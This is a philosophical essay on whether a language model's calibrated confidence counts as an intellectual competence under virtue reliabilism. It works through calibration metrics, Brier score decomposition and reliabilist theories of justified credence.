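# Is calibrated confidence in language models an intellectual competence?

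## Calibration in language models and the idea of intellectual competence

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a piece of writing continues. It is calibrated when the probabilities it gives to its answers match the share of those answers that turn out true. Suppose a model is asked who composed the opera *The Wreckers* and answers "Ethel Smyth" with a probability of 0.7. The answer is right, but one right answer cannot show whether 0.7 was an appropriate probability. Checking that requires many answers given the same probability. In an example from *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a model reports 70% confidence in 50 of its answers to trivia questions, and exactly 35 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level of confidence.

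Most people would think well of the judgement of someone who is right seven times in ten when "70% sure". That person has some grasp of the limits of what they know, and others can use the number to decide whether to check the answer. Whether a language model deserves the same credit is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Virtue reliabilism, an epistemological theory whose best-known defenders are Ernest Sosa and John Greco, holds that to know something is to get it right through a reliable intellectual ability. Because the theory puts so much weight on dependable success, it seems to give a machine the best chance of earning that credit. The opposing view is that calibration is only a statistical fact about a long list of stated probabilities and outcomes, not an ability.

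Few published works address this question directly. More address whether language models know things at all. For example, in *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) reviewed the standard philosophical definitions of knowledge and formalised versions of them that could apply to models.

### Calibration, and where a model's probabilities come from

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days when they forecast a 20% chance, and so on for every other forecast. If it rains on only half of the 70% days, the forecaster is overconfident. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025), citing the statistician Philip Dawid, describes calibration as agreement between a subjective probability (the forecast) and an objective frequency (how often it rained).

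Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, so a single forecast cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated. It also differs from accuracy. A forecaster who always says "50%" and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but not very accurate. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test in which 15 leading models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

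A language model computes probabilities whenever it generates text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The composer of *The Wreckers* was", a model might put 0.7 on "Ethel" and spread the remaining 0.3 over all the other tokens. Software then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. Every token in the reply therefore has a probability, whether or not the user sees it. A user can also ask the model how sure it is, but the model generates that number as more text, and it may not match the computed probabilities.

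Training determines these probabilities. The model is a neural network, a large set of simple units whose connections have numerical weights, and training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce a measured error. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the process into two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a collection of text and code that often contains trillions of words. The resulting base model can continue any text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction or hold a conversation. In the second stage, developers turn it into an assistant by training it first on examples of requests and good replies (instruction tuning), and then towards the replies that people prefer (preference tuning).

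The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

Pretraining and preference tuning therefore affect a model's probabilities differently. Pretraining rewards probabilities that fit the text, while preference tuning rewards replies that people like, and DeVilling argues that people tend to mark down replies that admit uncertainty. Tuned models are often less calibrated than the base models they came from. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports this for six models, but in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), three of eight tuned models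 were better calibrated than their base models. This history is relevant to the philosophical question because an ability is supposed to be fairly stable and its origin matters.

### From reliable processes to intellectual virtues

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Unlike wishful thinking, seeing things at close range in good light is such a process. The believer does not have to understand the process or be able to defend it. A small child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing it is there, even though the child knows nothing about retinas. Philosophers call theories of this kind externalist because what justifies a belief can be something the believer could not discover by reflection.

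An example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard shows a well-known weakness of simple reliabilism. A man forms his beliefs about the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its needle moves at random, but a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. The man's beliefs are always true, so the process that forms them is completely reliable, but he has no ability to tell the temperature, and few people would say that he knows it.

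Virtue reliabilists respond by requiring that the reliability come from an ability of the knower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, Sosa defines a competence as a disposition that is based in the agent and makes success highly likely when the agent performs in suitable conditions. Eyesight and a good memory are examples. The man with the thermometer does not succeed through a competence, because the basis of his success lies in the helper. Sosa uses "competence" and "intellectual virtue" for much the same thing, so it matters little whether "virtue" sounds too grand for a faculty like sight.

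Motive matters a great deal to a rival camp, the virtue responsibilists, who take intellectual virtues to be character traits such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness. Linda Zagzebski, a leading responsibilist, holds that any virtue requires both a characteristic motive and reliable success. For the intellectual virtues, she takes that motive to be a desire for contact with reality.

The reliabilist standard is easier for a machine to meet because we can test how often a language model succeeds without establishing that it wants the truth or inquires with care. Ohlhorst argues similarly in *Virtues for AI*, a survey of the kinds of virtue that artificial systems could have. On this argument, reliabilist virtues are the easiest to build because reliability is simple to measure and many philosophers hesitate to call such systems agents at all. Ohlhorst thinks that Sosa's account suits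 neural networks best. A further reason, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, is that Sosa's scheme for judging performances covers anything with an aim, including a heartbeat, which nobody intends.

Brogaard, in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, points out that most reliabilists now give character and responsible conduct some part in knowledge, and argues that Sosa and Greco have to go further and accept a motive directed at truth. Sosa distinguishes grades of knowledge, the lowest of which, animal knowledge, requires only the unreflective exercise of a reliable faculty. If Brogaard is right, a machine without motives might still have animal knowledge, but at some higher grade reliability alone would not be enough.

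### The argument for competence

One can reconstruct the case for the calibrated model as an argument with five premises. The argument takes conditions that Sosa and Greco developed with human knowers in mind and applies them to a model.

1. The model has confidence in its answers, of a kind that one can assess.
2. Its calibration is reliability of the right kind, the kind that reliabilists value.
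3. That reliability is a competence of the model.
4. When the model succeeds, its success is due to the competence.
5. Such successes are to the model's credit.

Each of these is open to challenge. The first needs more support than the fact that models produce numbers, since a number is not necessarily a degree of belief. Researchers who test models often speak of their credences, meaning degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) examines whether they mean this literally or as shorthand for something that involves no mind, and treats it as a serious possibility that such talk is "complete bunkum". Even if models do have credences, the current ways of measuring them may not work.

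The second premise faces the problem that calibration is different from reliability in the textbook sense. A reliable process yields mostly truths. But when a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.1, nine in ten of them are false, which makes the process that produced them very unreliable by the ordinary measure. Anyone who defends the premise has to say that the model is reliable at something else, matching its confidence to its chances of being right, and then show that this deserves the same regard as a good ratio of truths to falsehoods.

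The third premise raises the question of whose competence it is. Developers can compare a finished model's confidence with its results on a held-out set of questions, then rescale its probabilities with a single number so that the two agree better. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes this technique, temperature scaling, as calibration imposed from outside. It is like a man who always overstates his confidence and has a friend who takes twenty points off whatever he announces. The adjusted figures may be excellent, and one might say that the man and his friend together have become a better judge, but the man alone has not. A base model that is well calibrated after pretraining is different, because the basis of its calibration lies in its own weights, and Sosa's definition requires a basis in the agent.

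Sosa calls a success "apt" when it is due to the competence exercised, and Greco says that a success is to someone's credit when their ability explains it. Premises 4 and 5 rest on these ideas, which concern particular answers, whereas calibration is a property of the whole run of answers. The first three premises are enough for competence, but knowledge requires all five. A person could therefore accept that calibration is a competence of the model and still deny that the model knows, on this occasion, that the answer is Ethel Smyth.

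### The deflationary view

An opposing, deflationary view is that a model's calibration is only a statistical property of its output distribution and not a competence of the model. Millière and Buckner use "deflationary" more broadly, for the claim that the abilities of language models in general come down to memorisation and shallow pattern matching. Someone could hold the narrower view about calibration while granting that models reason well about mathematics or law.

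A deflationist can accept the figures, including the 35 right answers out of 50, and can even call the model reliable in the sense that a thermometer or a mortality table is reliable. The deflationist rejects premise 3, the claim that this reliability is a competence of the model. Premises 4 and 5 then fail too, since a success cannot be due to a competence that does not exist. A stricter deflationist also rejects premise 1 and holds that the model has no confidence, only numbers that people read as confidence.

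Several works support the view or come close to it. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* treats assessing and improving calibration as purely statistical matters. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* suggests that a model's professed confidence should carry little weight, since its training text teaches it the phrases that people use when they feel sure but not how accurate those people turn out to be. Ohlhorst argues that language models aim to reproduce the patterns of their training text, so any truth in their output is a by-product of how plausible a sentence sounds and how accurate the text was. At best, then, they have a practical virtue in producing language. Ohlhorst was writing about the early versions of ChatGPT, Bing and Bard, and the accompanying complaint that such systems are unreliable may be out of date. But the point about aims does not depend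 on reliability, and if competence is a disposition to succeed when one tries, it matters what, if anything, the model is trying to do.

DeVilling's position is harder to classify. The paper denies that models have beliefs, but allows that their outputs can be judged as though they were claims to knowledge, and describes virtues in machines as "functional dispositions in output". It then argues that calibration is not intellectual humility. A model may put 60% on its answer and still write, without qualification, that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712, so a well-calibrated model can mislead its reader. This is a good objection to the view that calibration makes a model modest. It is not an objection to the reliabilist claim, since humility about what one asserts is the kind of virtue responsibilists have in mind, and a person with excellent judgement can also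 bluster.

The weakest argument for the deflationary view goes from "statistical" to "only statistical". Meteorologists also measure a human forecaster's calibration statistically, by counting rainy days, and nobody concludes that the forecaster has no skill. Millière and Buckner identify a similar mistake, the redescription fallacy, in which people treat a model's training objective as a full description of what the model does, and so conclude that it only predicts tokens.

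Correcting that mistake does not establish a competence, however. Millière and Buckner also distinguish performance from competence, and count it against a model when it does well on a test but badly on trivial variations of it. The deflationist has a stronger case here. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that even where a model's assessment of itself is informative, it gets worse as the questions become less familiar. A defender can answer that human abilities have limits too, and that Sosa ties a competence to suitable conditions, so an archer who would miss in a gale still has her skill. But the defender then has to say which conditions are suitable for a language model, without simply picking the questions on which the model happens to be calibrated.

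## Reliability for degrees of belief

Reliabilists usually measure the reliability of a process by the share of the beliefs it produces that are true. This requires every belief to be true or false, and a credence is neither. If someone has a credence of 0.7 that their train will be late and it arrives on time, it would be odd to call the 0.7 false.

Tang argues in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that we can't measure the reliability of credences just by counting how many of the propositions turn out true. Suppose we know that it rains in our city on 90% of days, but we give rain a credence of only 0.51 for each day of next month, and it then rains every day. Every proposition turned out true, but 0.51 was much too low given what we knew.

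A better measure has to take account of how high each credence is. It could measure how close each credence came to the truth, so that 0.9 in a true proposition scores better than 0.6, or it could measure calibration. Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, observes that reliabilists never had to choose between closeness to the truth and calibration while they dealt only with all-or-nothing beliefs. If 95% of the beliefs a process produces are true, then most of them match the truth, and full confidence in them is also nearly calibrated. With credences, one process can be better calibrated than another even though its credences are further from the truth.

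### Calibration error, the Brier score and discrimination

Suppose that a model answers N questions and gives a probability to each answer. Put all the answers with the same probability into one group. For group k, let bₖ be the probability, nₖ the number of answers and rₖ the share of them that are right. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions if rₖ = bₖ in every group. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

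ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |rₖ − bₖ|

Real models seldom give exactly the same probability to many answers, so researchers group answers that fall within a range, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and compare the group's average confidence with its accuracy. Grouping can hide errors. Suppose a model is right on 75% of the answers to which it gives 0.65 and on 65% of the answers to which it gives 0.75, and there are equally many of each. The group's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the measured error is zero. When groups are small, a test will usually find some error even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Such a model that gives 0.7 to each of ten independent answers will get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time.

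The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability given to each answer and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better. An answer given a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

The squaring may look like a technicality, but without it a forecaster would do well to exaggerate. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between probability and outcome. Someone who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by reporting certainty. Under the Brier score they would expect to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting certainty, and no report does better than 0.7. A score whose expected value is best when people report the probability they actually hold is called a proper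 scoring rule. (Developers pretrain language models with another proper score, which helps to explain why base models are often well calibrated.)

The Brier score mixes several things together. Dunn sets out a result from the meteorological literature that splits it into calibration error and a remainder, refinement, which is low when each group of answers is mostly right or mostly wrong. Splitting refinement again gives three parts. If m is the share of all the answers that are right, then:

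Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

- Calibration error is Σ (nₖ/N) × (rₖ − bₖ)². It works like ECE with the gaps squared.
- Resolution is Σ (nₖ/N) × (rₖ − m)². It is high when accuracy differs a lot between groups, so it measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones.
- Base-rate uncertainty is m × (1 − m). It depends only on the overall share of right answers.

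A weather forecaster cannot change how often it rains, so base-rate uncertainty is the same for every forecaster in a city. When a language model assesses its own answers, however, the base rate m is its own accuracy. A model that gets 95% of the questions right and gives 0.95 to every answer has a Brier score of 0.0475, even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A difference between two models' Brier scores can therefore reflect how much they know more than how well they judge what they know.

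### Three models, the same answers

To avoid that complication, suppose three models give identical answers to the same 100 questions and get 75 right. Fifty of the questions are easy for them, and they get 45 of these right. The other fifty are hard, and they get 30 right. The models differ only in their confidence.

| Model | Confidence on the easy 50 | Confidence on the hard 50 | ECE | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution | Brier score |
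|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.165 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.049 | 0.0225 | 0.214 |

At 0.9 confidence, model A gave 45 right answers, with a squared error of 0.01 each, and five wrong answers, with 0.81 each. At 0.6, it gave 30 right answers, with 0.16 each, and 20 wrong answers, with 0.36 each. The errors add up to 16.5 over 100 answers, so A's Brier score is 0.165. The split gives the same figure, because base-rate uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for all three models and A's resolution reduces it by 0.0225.

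Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence does not distinguish good answers from bad ones. Suppose a user has time to check 50 of the answers. With A, the user checks the answers at 0.6 and catches 20 of the 25 mistakes. With B, the user has to pick at random and catches 12 or 13 on average.

Model C is overconfident, especially on the hard questions, where its confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.6. Yet a user who checks only C's answers at 0.9 can catch the same 20 mistakes as a user with A's answers. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, A and C each have a 70% chance of ranking the right one higher (counting ties as half), while B has a 50% chance. Someone who had seen C's record could convert its confidence into A's by reading every 0.99 as 0.9 and every 0.9 as 0.6, but no such conversion would help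 B. C still has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, so neither score on its own shows which models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Calibration without knowledge of the subject

Model B only has to get its average accuracy right to be calibrated, and a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing even less. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can get as close to calibration as they like in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. This holds even if an adversary who knows the forecaster's method controls the weather, provided the adversary has to settle each day's weather before seeing that day's random choice.

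The forecaster has to randomize, because an adversary who knew a fixed rule could work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Foster published a simpler procedure in 1999, in which the forecaster keeps a record of how often it has rained after each forecast. Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts of 60% and too seldom after forecasts of 70%. Rain tomorrow would worsen the record at 60% and improve the record at 70%, and a dry day would do the reverse. By choosing between 60% and 70% with a suitably weighted coin, the forecaster can make the expected improvement and harm to the record roughly cancel, whatever the weather. Over many days the average error shrinks to a small amount that depends on how finely the forecasts are spaced.

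So good calibration over a long run does not prove that the forecaster knows anything about the subject. It is weak evidence of ability unless discrimination comes with it, since the theorem guarantees nothing about resolution. But the procedure works only for a forecaster who learns the outcome of each forecast and adjusts. A finished language model answering a list of questions gets no such feedback, so the procedure does not explain good calibration on questions the model has never seen. Model B's method could still explain it, as could a mixture, in which a model has a rough idea of its overall accuracy and some slight sense of which answers are doubtful.

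### Calibration as reliability: Ramsey, Goldman and Dunn

Some philosophers nonetheless hold that reliability for degrees of belief is calibration. None of those discussed here writes about language models, so applying their accounts to models A, B and C extends them to a new kind of case.

The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 paper on truth and probability. Tang argues in *Ramsey's Reliabilism* that Ramsey anticipated modern reliabilism about credences in some detail. Ramsey thought that the mind works by habits and that people should judge an opinion by the habit that produced it. Suppose someone who sees a yellow toadstool habitually concludes that it is unwholesome. Their best credence in that conclusion is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Likewise, how much to trust a particular feeling of remembering depends on how often the event has really happened when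 that feeling occurred.

Tang stresses that Ramsey requires the credence to match the frequency but does not require the thinker to know the frequency. This makes the account easier for a model to satisfy, since the model needs no view of its own track record. But a thinker could meet the requirement by luck, by forming a habit of belief through a wild guess that happens to be correct. Ramsey did not discuss that case, but he remarked that we sometimes have to look to the wider habit of forming such habits. Tang suggests that this could answer the worry, because wild guesses about things from their colour do not generally lead to truth. The closest thing in a language model to a habit of forming habits is its training, so on this reading it would matter how a model became calibrated, as well as whether its credences match the frequencies.

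Alvin Goldman, the best-known defender of process reliabilism, considered a similar view in 1986 but rejected calibration as a measure of reliability because of a case much like model B. If 70% of the propositions a person has an opinion about are true, the person will be perfectly calibrated if they give each one a probability of 0.7, and Goldman thought it plainly wrong to call such a person perfectly reliable. He became more sympathetic to the idea in later work.

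Dunn tries to rescue calibration as a measure of reliability by including the credences a process would give in nearby situations as well as those it gives now. He sorts the propositions by credence and calculates the calibration error. To show why nearby situations matter, he imagines a professor who, each day, lies to every odd-numbered student who asks him a question and tells the truth to the others. Jane has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor, so everything she has learned from him is true, but we would not call her way of forming beliefs reliable. Similarly, if 70% of someone's propositions are true only by a fluke, a credence of 0.7 in all of them will not stay calibrated for long.

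If the figure is stable, however, the person who gives 0.7 to everything counts as perfectly reliable, and Dunn accepts this. In his example, one process for diagnosing broken fingers uses only swelling, and gives a credence of 0.7 that a swollen finger is broken. Another also uses pain, and gives 0.5 when there is little and 0.9 when there is a lot. If 70% of swollen fingers are broken, including 50% of those with little pain and 90% of those with a lot, both processes are perfectly calibrated. Any doctor would prefer the process that uses pain, but Dunn replies that it is better without being more reliable. Similarly, a doctor who concludes "the finger is broken or jammed" and one who concludes "the finger is broken" are equally reliable if each is right 90% of the time, although the second conclusion is more useful.

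Dunn also argues against measuring reliability by the average Brier score. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a blue patch in a tree, which is a blue jay 95% of the time, and a red patch, which is a cardinal 70% of the time because berries are red too. A credence of 0.7 in a cardinal is what the red patch warrants, while a credence of 0.6 in a blue jay is too low given the blue patch. But the 0.6 gets the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21, because blue patches are easier to interpret. If reliability determines justification, this measure wrongly makes the 0.6 better justified than the 0.7.

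By Dunn's measure, models A and B are equally reliable and C is less reliable than either. This is a reasonable account of "reliable", and it is enough to support the premise that calibration is a kind of reliability that reliabilists can value. But it makes that premise weaker than it sounded. If B's calibration is an ability, a person could acquire it by memorising a single number. Much of what we admire in people who judge their own answers well is discrimination, which Dunn treats as a separate intellectual virtue.

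### Grounds, and why anyone should want to match them

Tang thinks that calibration is not sufficient for a justified credence. In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, he imagines a forecaster who knows that it rains in a city on 20% of days and announces 20% every morning without looking at the latest data. The forecasts are calibrated, but if there is strong evidence of rain on Wednesday and she ignores it, her credence of 0.2 is no longer justified. Tang adapts the work of William Alston, who held that a belief is justified if its ground, such as a visual experience or a memory, makes it very likely to be true. On Tang's account, a credence of x in a proposition is justified if it meets two conditions:

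1. It rests on a ground that makes the probability of the proposition approximately x.
2. The person has no more inclusive ground that makes the probability something else.

Someone who seems to see an elephant but ignores their memory of taking a drug that causes elephant hallucinations fails the second condition. "Probability" here means hypothetical relative frequency, which is how often the proposition, or others like it, would be true across many cases with the same ground.

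On this account, whether model B's confidence is justified depends on the information B has. If nothing in B distinguishes the easy questions from the hard ones, its ground is the same for all 100 answers, 75% of answers with that ground are right, and its 0.75 is justified. But if B's internal states do distinguish them and its confidence stays the same, B is like the forecaster who ignores the data. Model A's confidence is justified if A has no further information. Model C's confidence is unjustified on the hard questions, where it gives 0.9 although its ground makes the answer 60% likely.

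In *What is justified credence?* (2018), Pettigrew objects to the second condition. In his example, two people have a credence of 0.5 that a die has landed on an even number, and both base it only on the fact that the die is fair. One has also learned that the number is less than 4 and that it is greater than 1, while the other has learned that it is 2 or 3. The first person therefore has a more inclusive ground, that the die is fair and the number is less than 4, which makes an even number only one-third likely. So on Tang's account the first person's credence is unjustified and the second's is justified, even though their total information is the same.

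Pettigrew's repair is to ask separately whether a credence fits the ground it rests on and whether it fits the person's total evidence. Suppose you draw a ball from an urn in which half the balls are white. You see that it is white and numbered 73, but you consider only the number and so give a credence of 0.5 to ball 73 being white. Your credence fits the ground you used but not your total evidence. The same is true of model B's credence if the model has information that it fails to use.

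Pettigrew argues that, after this repair, Tang's account is equivalent to a theory of justification based on Dunn's. The argument uses Juan Comesaña's proposal that the relevant process is always "forming this attitude on this ground". A process this narrow produces only one credence, x, in one proposition. It is calibrated if the proposition is true in a proportion x of the nearby situations in which the person has the ground, which is roughly what Tang means by saying that the ground makes the proposition's probability x.

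But Pettigrew thinks that neither Tang nor Dunn explains why we should care whether our credences are justified, and calls this the Connection Problem. A credence could match many quantities, such as the share of people with the same evidence who form any credence about the matter, so Tang and Dunn need to say why it is good to match the one they choose. Pettigrew argues that calibration cannot be valuable in itself because it is too easy to get. Anyone who has a credence in the negation of every proposition they consider can be perfectly calibrated by giving every proposition a credence of 0.5, since exactly half of those propositions are true.

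On Pettigrew's own account, a credence is justified if no other credence would have noticeably higher expected accuracy given its ground, where the expectation uses the objective probabilities. If the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, the objective probability itself has the highest expected accuracy, so the account approves the same credences as the repaired versions of Tang's and Dunn's theories. On this account, matching the frequency is valuable because it is the most accurate response to a given ground. For a hard question in the example, a confidence of 0.6 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.33 for model C's confidence of 0.9.

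This seems the best available reason for a reliabilist to value a model's calibration. It also explains why B's calibration is unimpressive, since B gives the most accurate response to a ground that contains very little information. It does not solve a problem that Pettigrew notes in Tang's theory and sets aside, which is how to say what the objective probabilities are.

### Accuracy across similar situations

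Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, objects that the accounts of Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew all allow people to break the rules of Bayesianism and still have fully justified credences. Bayesianism, the leading theory of rational credence, requires that credences obey the laws of probability and that people respond to new evidence by conditionalization, which means that their new credence in a claim should be the credence they previously had in it on the supposition that the evidence was true.

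Beddor measures reliability by accuracy, not calibration. The reliability of a credence is its average accuracy, by a strictly proper score, across situations relevantly similar to the actual one. A person's starting credences are justified only if they are sufficiently reliable, and later credences only if they were reached by a sufficiently reliable way of updating. Suppose it is raining in half of the similar situations, and looking out of the window gives you the right answer 90% of the time. The most reliable starting credence in rain is 0.5. If it then looks rainy, the most reliable response is to raise your credence to 0.9, as conditionalization also recommends.

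Beddor suggests that "sufficiently reliable" means the highest score the agent can achieve on the topic in question, which avoids the problem raised by Dunn's birdwatcher. The birdwatcher's 0.7 degree of belief that a red patch is a cardinal earns the highest score that a red patch allows, but the 0.6 that a blue patch is a blue jay scores well below what a blue patch allows.

Model A's average accuracy (1 minus the Brier score) is 0.835, B's is 0.8125 and C's is 0.786. Beddor's theory therefore separates A from B, unlike Dunn's. But the threshold is harder to apply to a model than to a person. A finished model's weights fix how it responds to a question. If the model can give no other response, C's score is the highest C can achieve, and C's inflated confidence counts as justified.

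Tang had already made a similar objection to judging a process against the others that an agent is able to use. If someone cannot follow a simple logical inference and so has too low a credence in its conclusion, their inability to do better does not make that credence perfectly justified. Beddor allows that such credences would fall short of the reliabilist ideal even if they were justified. It may be more useful to compare a model with what it could achieve after a small adjustment, such as converting C's numbers into A's, but then we have to decide which adjustments leave it the same model.

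Beddor acknowledges that the paper's case for conditionalization also has limits. Updating from your own starting credences is the most reliable method only if those credences were the best possible for your environment. If they were badly wrong, you would do better to update from different ones. The simplest version of the argument also assumes that whenever you learn something true, you learn that you have learned it.

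### Which questions to average over

Each of these accounts depends on a choice of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) defines a credence of 0.2 in a proposition as calibrated if one-fifth of the propositions relevantly similar to it are true. "Heads on the first toss" is similar to "heads on the second toss" but not to "six on the first roll of the die". In most cases, though, there is no agreed way to decide which propositions are similar. Counting hypothetical cases as well as actual ones does not help, since we still have to say which hypothetical cases are similar. Reliabilists face a version of this difficulty, known as the generality problem, because any particular act of forming a belief belongs to many types of process, some more reliable than others.

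Suppose the 50 easy questions in the example are about history and the 50 hard ones are about contract law. Model B is perfectly calibrated over all 100 questions but off by 15 points in each subject, underconfident in history and overconfident in law. A historian or a lawyer who relied on its 0.75 would be misled. Model A is calibrated in both subjects. But suppose that 25 of the history questions are about the ancient world, where A gets 20 right, and 25 are about modern Europe, where it gets all 25 right. Now A's 0.9 is 10 points too high for the ancient world and 10 points too low for modern Europe. If we kept dividing until each group held a single question, the answer in each group would be either right or wrong, and only a credence of 1 or 0 would match the result.

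A model can therefore be calibrated or uncalibrated depending on how we sort the questions, and it would be unfair to choose the sorting that gives the verdict we prefer. Anyone who claims that calibrated confidence is a competence has to say which conditions are suitable for a language model, and so needs a principled way to choose the sorting.

Tang considers the problem through a pupil, Ida, who hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and gives it a credence of 0.9. We could count how often Ida is right when she hears something from a human being, from a teacher, from this teacher about Darwin, or from this teacher speaking in a low voice. Tang follows Alston's answer, that the relevant type depends on the psychological mechanism that produced the credence. If Ida's mechanism responds in the same way to anything her biology teacher says about Darwin, whether in a high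 voice or a low one, then we should count all the cases in which this teacher tells her something about Darwin. This answer assumes that there is always a definite mechanism. Tang admits that it is not a full solution, and points out that rival reliabilist theories face the same difficulty.

Comesaña's similar proposal, which Pettigrew adopts, is that the relevant process is forming a given credence on the basis of a given ground. We still need to say what the ground is. Alston helps by defining it as the features of the input that the believer actually takes into account, rather than everything the believer could have noticed.

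Alston's answer suits a language model in one way, because the model's weights determine exactly which probabilities follow from which text, whereas nobody can write down the function that a person's mind applies to what a teacher says. But the same weights produce all the model's answers, so the function alone does not divide the questions into types. We would also need to know which features of a question affect the model's confidence, and experiments can partly show this. If changing a question's subject from history to law, while keeping its form the same, reliably lowers the confidence, then subject is part of the model's ground and we should test its calibration subject by subject. If the change has no effect, the model is treating history and law alike, and its combined calibration figure for the two is the fair measure of the process it uses, although a lawyer would still want to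 know how often it is right about contracts.

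## Where a language model's confidence is to be found

The accounts of reliability above measure how well a given credence fits the world. A person's credence is usually easy to identify, because people can tell us how sure they are, and their bets and hesitations show it too. For a language model, researchers have several numbers to choose from. The argument for competence starts from the premise that the model has confidence in its answers that can be assessed, which depends on whether any of these numbers is the model's own confidence.

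### Probabilities, samples and statements

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, which researchers calculate by multiplying the probability of each token given the text before it. If a model assigns "Ethel" a probability of 0.7 and then "Smyth" 0.98, the whole answer has a probability of 0.686. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is about 0.83. The mean makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but it is not the probability of the model giving the answer.

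In multiple-choice tests, researchers need only the probability of the chosen letter to measure a model's confidence. In a variant called P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the token "True". They can also ask many times and count how often the model answers "True", as *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) explains. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the probability of the answer itself is the only one of all these signals that exists by construction. Researchers have to elicit or interpret the others.

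Another measure is agreement among samples. The software picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose researchers ask a model 100 times who directed *Fight Club*. If it answers "David Fincher" 95 times, they infer a confidence of about 95% in that answer. For longer replies, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use a second model to compare each sentence with a set of fresh replies and calculate the share of those replies that do not contradict it.

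Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is, typically by prompting it for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Models express confidence in words too, such as "probably" and "I think", but someone has to assign these words probabilities before they can be scored.

### One answer in several wordings

A credence is about a proposition, which people can express in many ways, whereas token probabilities belong to particular wordings. Suppose a user asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympic Games, and a model's possible answers have these probabilities:

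- "Paris": 0.45
- "It's Paris": 0.30
- "The French capital": 0.15
- "Athens": 0.10

The model will name the right city 90% of the time, but no single wording has a probability above 0.45. A researcher who looked only at the probability of "Paris" would think the model was unsure of the answer. If the model had strongly preferred one wording, it would have looked twice as confident by this measure, even though it was just as likely to name the right city.

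Researchers deal with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. To calculate semantic entropy, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), they put two answers in one group if each implies the other, add up the probability in each group, and measure how spread out the probability is across the groups. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. In this example it is 1.78 bits over the four wordings but only 0.47 bits over the two cities.

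When we group "Paris" with "The French capital" and add their probabilities, though, we assume that the model connects the two descriptions as we do. They amount to the same answer only for someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France. A person who thought the capital was Lyon could be sure of one answer and reject the other.

### What would make talk of credences true

Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. "The model is 70% confident that Ethel Smyth composed *The Wreckers*" is a claim about the model's view of an opera, so it can't be shorthand for a claim about which token is likely to come next. Researchers also seem to mean more than that one can extract a usefully calibrated number from the model, though that would be enough for many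 engineering purposes. They often say that they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and they know that calibration does not guarantee this. If they cared only about the numbers, they would have no reason to worry that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, a possibility Lin, Hilton and Evans pointed out in 2022.

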